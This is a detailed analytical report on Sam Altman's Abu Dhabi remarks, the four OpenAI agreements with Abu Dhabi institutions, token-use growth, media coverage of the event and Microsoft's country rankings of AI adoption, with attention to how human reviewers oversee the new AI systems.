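AI could plausibly save more energy than it uses, but so far this is a hope. The same agency estimates that existing AI applications for monitoring grids and equipment could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times the 950 it expects data centres to use in 2030. The data-centre figure is a forecast, but the saving depends on companies and grid operators adopting the applications. Some of the saving would also be in fuel rather than electricity, and burning less gas in a factory doesn't by itself supply power to a data centre.

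### Tokens and the heaviest user

Altman said that each AI query needs less and less energy, but that lower costs encourage people to use AI more. Total energy use rises whenever the number of queries grows faster than the energy per query falls.

Suppose better chips and models halve the energy per query, and the price falls with it. Total energy use rises only if people respond by sending more than twice as many queries. If they send one and a half times as many, it falls by a quarter, and if they send three times as many, it rises by half. When efficiency raises total consumption, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

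Lower prices only partly explain the growth in AI use. The models have also improved, and people would use better models more even at the old price. A "query" used to mean a question and a short answer, but it can now mean a job that takes an agent hours. Tokens, the pieces of text AI companies count to measure use, are a steadier unit. One token is about three quarters of an English word.

Altman said that six years ago, the heaviest user inside OpenAI used about 100,000 tokens a month, which is 75,000 words or roughly one novel. He said the heaviest user now uses about 500 billion a month. That is a five-million-fold increase in six years, equivalent to doubling about every 3.2 months or growing 13-fold each year.

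No plausible gain in efficiency could offset that. Even if the energy used per token had fallen to a thousandth, the heaviest user would still account for 5,000 times as much energy as the heaviest user six years earlier.

The growth rate depends on the starting date. Altman had used the same example at an event on 2 June 2026, but there he dated the 100,000 tokens to six and a half years earlier and said the current top user consumed about 100 billion a month, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month*. The 100,000 came from the earliest data he could find, according to TechNews' *奧特曼曝 OpenAI 內部 token 用量冠軍，每月消耗 1,000 億 token* (2026). If those data are from the end of 2019, the rise to 500 billion took nearly seven years and the doubling time is about 3.7 months. The figures are only precise enough to support a doubling time of three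 to four months.

The two speeches also imply a fivefold rise in the top user's consumption between June and November, which is probably misleading because other reports already gave higher figures by June. Sunil notes that Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, had posted a screenshot showing 603 billion tokens in 30 days, worth $1.3 million. The New York Times had reported that one OpenAI employee used 210 billion in a week. Some of the apparent rise may therefore come from differences in whom OpenAI counted and how.

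Five hundred billion tokens a month is about 190,000 a second, day and night. No one could read or write that much, so the "user" must be a person in charge of a great many agents. In the 10,000-agent experiment, for example, the agents would together have got through 500 billion tokens in four days if each handled about 145 a second, which is a believable speed.

The heaviest user's consumption is a poor guide to everyone else's. In June, Altman said that 100,000 tokens a month had become roughly the average per person in the world. The top user, at 500 billion tokens a month, therefore consumes about five million times the average. With some eight billion people, the world total would be about 800 trillion tokens a month, and the top user's share would be less than a tenth of one per cent. In a smaller group, the same user would distort the average far more. If 1,000 people each used 100,000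 tokens a month, adding one who used 500 billion would raise the average to about 500 million, even though the other 1,000 people's use had not changed.

Even ordinary heavy users are nowhere near the leader's factor of five million. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) found that a typical "power user" draws on about seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as a typical user, though that isn't the same measure as tokens.

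Token counts also measure how much AI people use rather than how much it helps them, and OpenAI, which sells tokens, gains when people treat a high count as an achievement. Some of its customers had stopped doing so by the summer. Sunil reports that Uber capped spending on AI coding tools at $1,500 a month per employee for each tool, and that Amazon reportedly scrapped an internal leaderboard of AI use as costs rose sharply. Altman said in June that the cost of AI, which nobody had raised at the start of the year, had become "a huge issue" for companies.

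## The four agreements signed the same day

Only one of the four agreements came with a new system already in use, a trial in which OpenAI's models help Abu Dhabi officials check food imports. The other three were mostly plans. The contracts don't appear to be public, and nearly all the detail comes from the parties' own descriptions, mainly an official statement that Gulf News published in English and Al Bayan in Arabic.

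| Agreement | Signatories | Length | In use on 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-Readable Government | Abu Dhabi government, OpenAI | Not stated | Food-import pilot |
| AI agents at ADNOC | ADNOC, Inception42 (for G42), OpenAI | "Multi-year" | Nothing new announced, though staff already had ChatGPT |
| Investment analysis | Mubadala, Inception42, OpenAI | Not stated | Nothing announced |
| Government, business and education | Inception42, OpenAI | Five years | Nothing announced |

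Inception42 is a party to three of the four agreements. Only the Abu Dhabi government dealt with OpenAI without going through G42, so G42 presumably stands to earn money from most of what OpenAI sells under the agreements.

### Machine-Readable Government

People write regulations for other people to read, with conditions, exceptions and cross-references spread over many pages. In the Machine-Readable Government project, Abu Dhabi is translating a defined set of its policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can check applications against. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement leads the project, and the first pilot is with the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority.

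The published accounts don't describe the pilot's rules or software. As an invented example, a rule might allow frozen chicken into Abu Dhabi only if it has a veterinary certificate and at least half its shelf life left.

Staff first put the rule into machine-readable form. They might record each of the two conditions separately, with its exceptions, the documents that would satisfy it and the clause it comes from. To do this, they must settle questions that the original text left open, such as whether to measure shelf life from the day the ship docks or the day the importer applies. Human inspectors settle such questions as they arise, and may reach different answers. Settling them in advance treats importers more consistently, but it also gives whoever translates the rule some power over what it means.

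An importer then applies, attaching a certificate, an invoice and a picture of the label. The AI system checks the documents against the conditions. If the chicken had a year of shelf life left on 1 January and reaches port on 1 August, about 42% remains, so it fails.

The system then reports the failure together with the clause on shelf life. According to the official statement, officials can trace every assessment to the rule that governs it.

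Finally, an official makes the decision. They can open the clause, check the dates and refuse the shipment, or find that the system misread the label. Officials keep oversight of the final decision and are accountable for it, which matters to an importer who wants to challenge a refusal. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) describes the AI as returning "decisions", but the official text in both languages describes it as assisting officials with routine assessments.

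If the system applies a rule for fresh meat to frozen chicken, an official who follows the link will probably notice. But if it overlooks a rule, there is no link to follow. Wrong approvals are therefore more worrying than wrong refusals, especially since importers will complain if they are refused but not if their bad chicken is approved.

The other safeguard, the official's review, depends on how carefully officials keep checking. If, hypothetically, the AI is right about 98 applications in 100 and officials catch half of its mistakes, one application in 100 ends in a wrong decision. If officials grow used to the AI being right and catch only a tenth of its mistakes, the figure rises to 1.8 in 100. Abu Dhabi has not released an error rate for the pilot, or for the officials who did the work without AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new process is more accurate than the old one.

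The statement describes the pilot as "already in production", and the Arabic version describes it as in actual operation, so it seems to handle real imports rather than test cases. But it is still a pilot, covering one agency and one subject.

Abu Dhabi also calls the project the world's first "AI-native" initiative of its kind. The claim to be first depends on the term "AI-native", because New Zealand's government was already experimenting with writing rules as computer code in 2018. Using a language model to read the applications is newer and more useful, since importers' documents come in many formats that older software handled badly.

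### Running the models inside the UAE

The pilot's AI processing runs in data centres inside the UAE, under what OpenAI calls "inference residency". Inference is the work a finished model does to answer a request. It is separate from training, the much larger computation that produces the model. When the AI checks a shipment of chicken, the computation happens in the UAE, though OpenAI developed the model in the United States.

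The main advantage is control over data. An importer's invoices contain prices and suppliers' names, and other permits could involve medical or criminal records. A government will more readily process such data with AI if the data stay in the country. ADNOC's agreement has a similar provision, under which G42 supplies the computing. ADNOC's data on oil reservoirs are among the emirate's most valuable secrets.

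This falls well short of independence from the United States. OpenAI still owns the models and could withdraw them, or be forced to if Washington changed its export rules. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, also lets US authorities demand data that American companies control abroad. The official statement does not address where OpenAI or its customers keep records after the computation, and these may be stored somewhere other than where the computation runs.

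The chips were probably not in Stargate UAE, which does not seem to have started up by then. The statement mentions only "UAE data centres". Local computing also carries a risk of attack, which would have seemed remote before Iran attacked data centres in the country in March. A government that uses local chips to check its permits needs a way to keep checking them if it loses those chips.

### OpenAI Frontier at ADNOC

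ADNOC's agreement is about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. A company that uses many of them soon has a coordination problem. For example, one agent might schedule a refinery unit for repair in the same week that another has promised the unit's output to a customer.

OpenAI's product for this is Frontier, which it launched in February 2026 as a platform for businesses to build and manage agents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*. MEED's *Adnoc signs major AI agreement with OpenAI and G42* (2026) describes its purpose as connecting and coordinating agents across complex operations. In the refinery example, the sales agent would receive notice of the repair before it sold the fuel.

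ADNOC plans to start with field master planning. An oilfield's master plan covers where to drill, in what order, how fast to produce and what pipelines and plants to build. Each choice affects the others. Drilling more wells brings the oil up sooner but requires bigger processing plants, and producing too fast can leave oil stranded in the rock. According to EconoTimes' *ADNOC Signs OpenAI Frontier Deal With G42, Gulf News Reports* (2026), the system will draw on decades of records covering stacked reservoirs, thousands of wells and hundreds of surface facilities. It will assess geology, infrastructure and costs together.

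ADNOC expects to prepare complex plans in hours instead of months. Three months is about 500 working hours, so a system that took ten hours would be 50 times as fast. The larger benefit might be better plans, since a team that used to have time for two or three alternatives could compare a hundred. Al Jaber made roughly this argument when he said the next step in AI was "making possible what was previously beyond reach" rather than only doing things faster.

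Still, the hours cover only preparing a plan. ADNOC's engineers will have to check it before they spend billions of dollars on it, which may take weeks. A plan that misjudges a reservoir can also look sensible until the wells produce less than expected years later, so ADNOC will be able to confirm the system's speed long before the quality of its plans.

The second planned use is to value crude oil still underground. Agents would continuously forecast supply, demand, prices and profit margins, then work out how a decision at one stage affects the rest, from production through refining and shipping to trading. For example, if a barrel would sell for $70 as crude or $80 as fuel, and refining costs $6, refining it earns $4 more. If shipping the fuel then costs $5 a barrel more than shipping the crude, ADNOC does better to sell the crude, and perhaps to pump more from a different field.

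The forecasts are the least convincing part of this. Oil traders with a lot of money at stake forecast prices badly, and there is little reason to expect ADNOC's agents to beat the market by much. But the company could still gain by getting its drilling, refining and sales departments to use the same assumptions, which they may not be doing now.

The agreement also includes employee training and cybersecurity work under an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Blue. Neither ADNOC nor OpenAI has announced when the new system will start.

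ADNOC's safeguard is weaker than the government's. In a post on X, which webindia123 quoted in *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* (2026), the company said its experts would "retain oversight of consequential decisions". Agents could therefore make other decisions themselves, and ADNOC has not explained which decisions count as consequential. Some arrangement like this is hard to avoid, because a person cannot approve every adjustment in a continuous process. But small decisions can add up to a large one, for instance if an agent raises a well's output slightly every day for a month.

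### What ADNOC is first at

ADNOC says it is the first energy company to use Frontier. The claim is easy to misread, partly because the official English statement uses a lowercase f in "OpenAI's frontier technology". In the AI industry, "frontier" usually means the most advanced models available, and ADNOC can hardly have been the first energy company to use those. Sky News Arabia's *أدنوك توقّع اتفاقية شراكة نوعية مع أوبن إيه آي وجي42* (2026) gives the narrower, more plausible claim that ADNOC is the first to use the platform that links agents and coordinates their work.

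ADNOC had already used OpenAI's models. ENERGYai, an earlier system for tasks such as interpreting seismic surveys and monitoring operations, was to include them, JPT reported. AIQ, an Abu Dhabi company, developed ENERGYai with ADNOC's experts, G42 and Microsoft. Frontier will supplement that system, according to B.T.'s *Arabisk olieselskab indgår aftale med OpenAI* (2026), a Danish report based on ADNOC's press release. ADNOC had also introduced ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, to more than 40,000 employees, though it is unclear how many use it regularly.

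So ADNOC was the first company in its industry to sign up for the product, which was about nine months old, but it had not yet put it to use that day. OpenAI knows who its customers are and took part in the announcement, so the claim to be first is probably true. ADNOC likes claims of this kind. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, described ADNOC as the first energy company to give generative AI to its whole workforce, in November 2023. Together these claims are decent evidence that ADNOC buys AI early, but much weaker evidence about how much it gains from it.

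### Mubadala and the five-year agreement

Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks. An investment fund could use such a system to read thousands of company reports and pick out the few worth an analyst's time. The published description is too general to show whether the AI will draft memos for junior staff or influence where billions of dollars go.

MGX, which Mubadala helped to found, has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Mubadala asks OpenAI's model about an AI company, that company may be a competitor of OpenAI or a business in which MGX has a stake. There is no evidence that OpenAI's models favour OpenAI in such cases, but a careful fund would test for it. The official statement describes local computing for ADNOC and the government, and human review for the government, but it contains no promise of either for Mubadala, though the contract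 may well cover both.

The five-year agreement between Inception42 and OpenAI is the broadest and vaguest of the four. The two companies will support AI adoption in government, business and education across the UAE. For large organisations, OpenAI will supply models and engineers, while Inception42 will adapt the models and provide consultants. This looks like a sales partnership in which Inception42, a well-connected local company, finds customers and does much of the work to adapt the product for them.

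It is also the agreement most relevant to Altman's remark, because it covers the whole country. If it works, a school in Fujairah or a manufacturer in Sharjah could be using OpenAI's models by 2031. But the companies named no schools, age groups, education products or business customers. They could meet the published terms by signing up a handful of large organisations in Abu Dhabi.

### Prices, volumes and targets

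The published accounts don't give a price for any of the four agreements. The best guide to the scale is the ENERGYai contract, which AIQ valued at $340 million over three years, or about $113 million a year. A Frontier contract of similar size would cost less than 0.4% of ADNOC's planned capital spending, which is about $30 billion a year. Saving even 1% of that spending through better planning would be worth about $300 million a year. ADNOC can therefore afford to buy the system without being at all sure that it will work, so the purchase is weaker evidence of confidence than a similar one by a small company would be.

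How ADNOC will pay is also unknown. A fixed fee would encourage it to use the agents as much as possible, while per-token pricing would make it watch its costs.

The Abu Dhabi government also did not disclose how many import applications the pilot had handled, or what share of the total they were. ADNOC did not give the number of agents, and Inception42 and OpenAI set no public target for users. The official statement describes the agreements as "moving beyond AI adoption towards its deployment at scale", which is generous because one is a pilot and the other three are plans.

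A target for the government project emerged four days after the signing. Abu Dhabi aims to cut processing times from days to minutes, according to Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*. A senior official also told him that the partnership had begun early in the year. That explains how a pilot could be running on the day of the ceremony, and it makes the project more credible than one that existed only as a press release. (The project belongs to a wider effort on which the emirate is spending $3.5 billion, according to Rashid (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*.)

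The target is plausible for simple applications, which probably spend most of those days waiting in a queue. It also puts pressure on the main safeguard, which is the official's review. Five minutes per application, or 12 an hour, may be enough for an official to follow a link and check a date. At one minute each, the official is more likely to approve whatever the AI recommends.

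## How regional and international media reported the remarks

State-owned media in the UAE headlined Altman's ranking of the country, which apparently received almost no coverage elsewhere. WAM, the state news agency, led with it, and other UAE outlets ran WAM's text. Abroad, Reuters reported Altman's comments on energy, Turkey's Anadolu Agency reported his comments on human judgement, and several other outlets wrote about the agreements.

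### WAM's two reports

WAM published two reports on Altman on 2 November. The morning report covered his meeting with Sheikh Khaled and the four agreements. It included his written statement about a "bold, global standard", but not his remark on stage. Al Bayan had this report online at 9 a.m., possibly before Altman had spoken.

The evening report, which Emarat Al Youm published at about 8 p.m. and credited to WAM, covered the session itself. Its headline and first sentence paraphrase the remark, but WAM gave no reason for the ranking. From the second sentence on, the report covers OpenAI's agreements with ADNOC and G42, then work, science and energy.

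Al Ittihad published nearly the same words later that night but credited them to its own news centre. Its headline differs from WAM's only in the style of the quotation marks, and its opening sentence puts Altman's name before his job title instead of after it. A reader who saw both newspapers could easily have thought that two journalists had heard Altman say this.

WAM also published the report in English, and the Dubai news site Emirates 24|7 ran it at 9:34 p.m. with WAM as the author. Emirates 24|7's headline, *UAE world's most forward-looking country for AI adoption* (2026), is narrower than the Arabic one, which ranks the UAE first in AI as a whole. Altman was speaking English, so the word "adoption" was probably dropped in the Arabic translation.

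WAM's English report also makes IT Business Net's quotation of the remark, the best available, less valuable as evidence. The quotation is very close to WAM's English headline and was published three days later, so IT Business Net could have copied it from WAM rather than taken it from the session. WAM's Arabic text lacks the word "consistently", but this doesn't rule out copying because the word may have been in the English text.

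Altman probably said "the most", since WAM used the phrase in both languages and anyone could check it against the organiser's video. But WAM and IT Business Net may not be independent sources.

### Al Bayan and Gulf News

Al Bayan published its own account of the session at 9:20 p.m. The headline was about the "new renaissance" and the subheading about keeping technology in the service of people. The remark about the UAE appears in the 13th of 14 paragraphs, in the weaker form "among the most". It is introduced with the Arabic for "he also described", which suggests the reporter may have considered it a secondary point.

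Al Bayan's article is much longer than WAM's and describes the 10,000 agents and the growth in token use in detail, so the paper presumably followed the session or had a fuller record of it. That makes the article the best independent evidence that Altman praised the UAE, and Al Bayan treated the praise as a minor point.

Al Bayan's byline alone does not show whether a report is original, so a reader has to compare the wording. The newspaper also put its own name on the morning text about the crown prince, which had the same headline and opening sentence as the text Emarat Al Youm credited to WAM almost nine hours later.

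Gulf News also ran the morning text and credited it to WAM. Altman's written statement is in the fifth paragraph. The article lacks the stage remark because WAM's text lacked it, but Gulf News may have run the remark in another article.

Readers of Gulf News could still have formed much the same impression. Beside the article, the newspaper linked to stories about the UAE's first place in a ranking of AI use and a plan to train 20,000 Abu Dhabi government employees in AI by the end of 2026.

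### The National as interviewer and reporter

The National's own editor-in-chief had interviewed Altman, so the newspaper was reporting on an event it had helped create.

The newspaper's own editor conducted the interview. As an experienced journalist who chose the questions, she was better placed than anyone else to ask Altman how he had arrived at his ranking, though it isn't clear whether she did. Her role also gave the newspaper less reason to call the interview dull or evasive.

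The National's main report, by Gnana, had human control of AI in the headline and energy in the line below, rather than leading with the compliment. A separate article, The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026), covered the signing. At the end of the week, the newspaper's closing report on ADIPEC, by Rahman, put energy security ahead of AI in its headline.

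Altman's remarks on human control were probably a better story than his opinion of the UAE, which matters mostly to people who live there. He runs one of the companies that could lose control of a powerful AI system, so what he says about control matters to people everywhere.

### Coverage outside the UAE

EconoTimes, a site that summarises other outlets' news, published an early roundup of international coverage at 2:44 p.m. Abu Dhabi time, drawing on The National, Reuters, Anadolu and the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's press office. Reuters had reported Altman's view that the electricity AI needs may affect both its price and its availability. Anadolu had reported that he wanted human judgement, creativity and accountability to remain central.

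EconoTimes' article leaves out the remark about the UAE. Its sources, Reuters and Anadolu, may have included the remark further down in their own reports. Giving it less prominence would make sense for Reuters, which has many clients in finance, because a warning that electricity will limit AI is much more useful to investors than a compliment to the host country.

The Next Web, a European technology site, covered the agreements in an article by Stanciuc, who named the Abu Dhabi Media Office as her source but largely rewrote its statement. WAM's version opened with the crown prince's meeting and called ADNOC's agreement "landmark", while Stanciuc opened with what officials were using the AI for and put "AI-native" in quotation marks. The summary of her article also quotes Altman saying AI "is going to transform the economics of the energy world". That quote is not in WAM's morning text, so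 she seems to have had a second source.

In China, Jiemian News's *阿布扎比与OpenAI签署四项协议* (2026), which the portal Sina carried, condensed the official announcement into two sentences and did not quote Altman or mention his remark. In Taiwan, Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026), in the technology newspaper Digitimes, reported the agreements and added, as the official announcement had not, that funds in the region were discussing an investment in OpenAI.

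Timing may explain why some outlets left out the remark. Jiemian's article appeared on Sina at 11:23 a.m. Abu Dhabi time and Stanciuc's at 5:46 p.m., while Emarat Al Youm did not post WAM's report of the remark until about 8 p.m. Journalists working from official texts during the day may never have seen it. They could have watched the session, but few editors would ask them to when a finished statement was already available.

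Bloomberg, AFP and CNBC do not appear to have reported the remark, though the evidence is weak because Bloomberg and AFP sell much of their work to subscribers. The trade press seems to have been more interested in ADNOC. MEED, which covers business and energy projects in the Middle East, made the company's agreement its headline.

In the table below, "no" means that the remark does not appear anywhere in the article. "Unclear" means that it does not appear in the headline, the opening or another outlet's summary, but the full article may still include it.

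| Outlet | Main subject | UAE remark | Where | Source used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emarat Al Youm | The remark | Yes | Headline and first sentence | WAM |
| Al Ittihad | The remark | Yes | Headline and first sentence | Very likely WAM |
| Emirates 24/7 | The remark | Yes | Headline | WAM |
| Al Bayan | "New renaissance" | Yes, as "among the most" | 13th of 14 paragraphs | Apparently the session |
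| IT Business Net | Energy | Yes | Body, as a quotation | Not known |
| Gulf News | Crown prince's meeting and the agreements | No | – | WAM |
| Gnana, The National | Human control | Unclear | – | Its editor's interview |
| Reuters | Energy | Unclear | – | Not known |
| Anadolu | Human judgement | Unclear | – | Not known |
| EconoTimes | Human control and the agreements | No | – | Other outlets and the Abu Dhabi Media Office |
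| Stanciuc, The Next Web | The agreements | Unclear | – | Abu Dhabi Media Office |
| Jiemian News | The agreements | No | – | Apparently the official statement |
| Lee, Digitimes | The agreements and OpenAI's funding | Unclear | – | Not known |

### Why the reprints don't confirm each other

Five outlets in the table definitely carried the remark, but they probably draw on only two independent accounts, WAM's and Al Bayan's. Three of the outlets ran WAM's text, and IT Business Net may also have taken its quotation from WAM. The WAM and Al Bayan accounts disagree about whether Altman put the UAE first.

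Suppose a reporter gets a remark like this wrong one time in ten. If three reporters each listened to the session and wrote it up separately, all three would be wrong about once in a thousand times. If three newspapers printed one reporter's text, all three would be wrong one time in ten, exactly as if only one of them had printed it. (Real reporters make some of the same mistakes, for instance when a speaker mumbles, so one in a thousand is too optimistic. But separate reports would still be far better evidence than reprints.)

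In its English report on the agreements, WAM wrote the name Frontier with a lowercase f. Jiemian News reported in Chinese that ADNOC was the first company in its industry to adopt OpenAI's "advanced artificial intelligence technology". That is wrong, or at least very misleading, because ADNOC's staff already had ChatGPT. A reader who saw the claim in both languages might have felt surer of it, although the Chinese version was probably just a translation of WAM's ambiguous phrase.

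Emarat Al Youm and Gulf News reprinted WAM's report and credited the agency. Newspapers commonly do this because they can't send a reporter to every event. But WAM is a state agency, and its editors, who had to pick one point from a long session, chose Altman's compliment to the UAE.

Media coverage of the speech, however extensive, can confirm that Altman said the UAE is ahead of other countries, but it cannot show whether he was right.

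### Who owns the UAE outlets

The UAE outlets that definitely carried the remark are all government-owned. WAM belongs to the federal government and Al Ittihad to Abu Dhabi's state media company. Emarat Al Youm, Al Bayan and Emirates 24|7 belong to Dubai Media, which the Dubai government owns.

Gulf News is privately owned by the Dubai company Al Nisr Publishing. The National used to belong to Abu Dhabi's state media company and now belongs to International Media Investments. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice-president of the UAE and the president's brother, owns that company. He also became chairman of Mubadala, one of the institutions that made agreements with OpenAI, in 2023.

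Whether a newspaper ran a flattering headline seems to have depended less on its owner than on whether it sent someone to follow the session or waited for WAM's report. Emarat Al Youm and Al Bayan have the same owner, but one led with the remark while the other put it near the end and softened it. The National, whose owner is a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, chose a different headline.

State ownership might have more influence on what newspapers leave out. Neither Al Bayan's account nor Gulf News's article mentions that Emirati investors were negotiating to put billions of dollars into OpenAI, which readers would want to know when weighing Altman's praise. But Jiemian's article, from an outlet that nobody in Abu Dhabi or Dubai owns, doesn't mention it either. Journalists who work from an official statement tend to repeat its omissions, whoever employs them.

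### The National's editorial and the lack of criticism

On the morning of 3 November, The National published an editorial supporting the agreements. The editorial, *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), argued that Abu Dhabi is showing how advanced technology and reliable government can strengthen each other.

AI can check an import application properly only if the rules are clear and officials apply them consistently, so a well-run government will get more out of it than a chaotic one. AI could in turn make that government's decisions more consistent. If this works in Abu Dhabi, other governments could copy it, and the agreements would then matter well beyond the UAE.

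But the editorial came out less than a day after the signing, when the main evidence was the food-import pilot. It is too early to write that Abu Dhabi "is showing" that AI and reliable government strengthen each other, though it might eventually show this. If officials stopped checking the AI's recommendations, people outside the government might be the first to notice, and a newspaper that belongs to the vice-president is poorly placed to investigate.

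The editorial's thesis also differs from Altman's remark, because it is about how one emirate governs, whereas he ranked a whole country against every other. Someone could accept the editorial and still think that Singapore, for example, was further ahead in adopting AI.

Nobody seems to have published an independent criticism of the remark. IT Business Net's commentary came closest to being sceptical of the session by pointing out that Altman was speaking as a buyer of energy, but it was not about the UAE's record on AI. Lee's article reported the funding talks, the fact most useful to a sceptic, alongside the agreements.

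The lack of criticism is weak evidence that Altman was right. UAE law makes it a crime to damage the state's reputation online, so local journalists who disagreed with him had good reason to keep quiet. Foreign journalists were free to object, but a guest's polite remark to his hosts is rarely newsworthy. Gulf News seems to have come closest to checking the remark, by linking to the ranking of AI use, but the link appeared beside an article that did not include the remark.

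## How the UAE compares with other countries in using AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest figures on AI use by country, which put the UAE first in the world. The UAE places lower in the published rankings for ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Comparable figures on companies' use of AI are scarce. In digital government, several countries have ranked ahead of the UAE.

### How many people use AI

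From April to June 2026, 73.3% of UAE residents aged 15 to 64 used generative AI products, which produce text, images or other material on request, according to Microsoft's latest estimates, reported in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). Singapore came second with 64.3%, and no other country reached 50%. RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026) gives the same figures for both countries. The estimates cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

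The 70.1% figure in the headline beside Gulf News's report of the signing covered January to March, so it was out of date by November.

| Share of people aged 15–64 using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
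| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| Qatar | 35.7% | 38.3% | 41.8% | 43.5% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 36.9% | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The UAE's lead over Singapore in AI adoption grew from under one percentage point to nine in about a year. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reported the widening gap in September, shortly before Altman spoke.

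But Altman said the UAE had "consistently" been ahead since November 2022. Microsoft's series starts in the first half of 2025, with some data from late 2024, and at that point the two countries were practically level. The series can't show which country was ahead in the first two years after ChatGPT came out.

### How Microsoft calculates the share

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft estimates AI use without asking people whether they use it. The researchers start with Windows users who let Microsoft collect diagnostic data, and work out what share of them visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They reduce that share in countries where fewer people have computers. They then add an estimate for phones, based on how much of the country's web traffic comes from phones rather than computers, and subtract the people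 they would otherwise count twice.

Suppose half the computer users in a hypothetical country use AI, and the adjustment for computer ownership is 0.8. Then 40% of the population uses AI on a computer. If phones produce 1.2 times as much web traffic as computers, the share using AI on a phone is 48%. Misra and colleagues assume that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone, so 40% of the 48%, or about 19% of the population, do both. The share using AI on either device is therefore 40 + 48 − 19, or about 69%.

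People who use AI at their desks are surely more likely to use it on their phones too. If all of them did, the total in the example would be 48% instead of 69%. Misra and colleagues say their assumption could make the result slightly too high, but at levels like the UAE's the error could be large. The assumption raises every country's figure, though, so the UAE's percentage is less certain than its rank.

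The way Microsoft handles missing data is a bigger problem for the ranking. In parts of Europe, most users refuse to share diagnostic data, so Microsoft moves those countries' figures towards the world average. Suppose half of a country's computer users use AI, compared with 20% worldwide, and people there share data at half the average rate. Microsoft would then use 35% for that country instead of 50%. Some European countries may therefore be closer to the UAE than the ranking suggests.

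Countries with fewer than two million people don't get their own figure at all, which rules out Estonia, Iceland and Luxembourg.

Microsoft measured whether people had used an AI product during the period, not whether they used one daily or at work. Gulf News' *UAE tops global rankings in AI adoption in the workplace* overstated this by reporting that 59.4% of the UAE's working-age population used AI tools daily. The measure leaves out people with under 90 minutes of usage a month, but that threshold appears to apply to computer use in general rather than to AI.

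### The UAE's low-paid workers

The UAE has many construction workers, drivers, cleaners and domestic workers, most of whom have a phone but no computer. Microsoft's method could easily overstate how much they use AI.

The adjustment for computer ownership depends on the average number of computers per person. A country where office workers have two computers each and labourers have none can have the same average as a country where everyone has one. Microsoft would then assume that the labourers use AI at the same rate as the office workers.

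A rough calculation suggests that this matters. Many of these workers come from South Asia, and Misra and colleagues estimated that 33% of Pakistanis with internet access used AI in 2025. Suppose that half of the UAE's working-age residents are in manual or domestic jobs and that 40% of those workers use AI, which allows for a year's growth. The overall rate could then reach 73.3% only if 107% of everyone else used AI, which is impossible. If only a third of working-age residents are in such jobs, 90% of everyone else would have to use it, which is possible but very high.

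So either low-paid workers in the UAE use AI much more than internet users in Pakistan do, or Microsoft's estimate is too high. Both are probably partly true, since people who move abroad for work have good reason to use a free tool that can translate and write letters.

The UAE could still be first. Singapore would be ahead only if Microsoft had overstated the UAE's figure by more than nine points relative to Singapore's, and Ireland only if the overstatement relative to its figure were more than 23 points. Singapore also has many migrant labourers, so some of the error would cancel out when comparing it with the UAE.

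### Microsoft's interest in the result

Microsoft has a lot of business in the UAE. In 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. In November 2025 it said its total investment in the country would reach $15.2 billion by the end of 2029. Its activities also include training for 55,000 government employees, according to *UAE continues to top world in AI adoption with 70.1% usage rate* (Reddy, 2026).

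In January, Microsoft (2026) attributed the UAE's lead to early investment in infrastructure and skills and to the government's adoption of AI. Microsoft sells cloud computing, training and software to governments, so it would probably offer that explanation even if it were wrong.

The numbers are more trustworthy than the explanation. Microsoft has published its formula and the data for each country, and its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the company's home country, the United States, only 21st. If Microsoft adjusted its figures to please governments, it would probably have started with the American one. Microsoft concedes in the same report that "no single metric is perfect". A subtler risk is that it has little reason to look hard for errors that favour an important partner.

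### Use of Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic publishes figures on Claude use by country, and the UAE is not among the top countries it has reported so far. Each country's score is its share of all Claude use divided by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with a score of 1 uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population.

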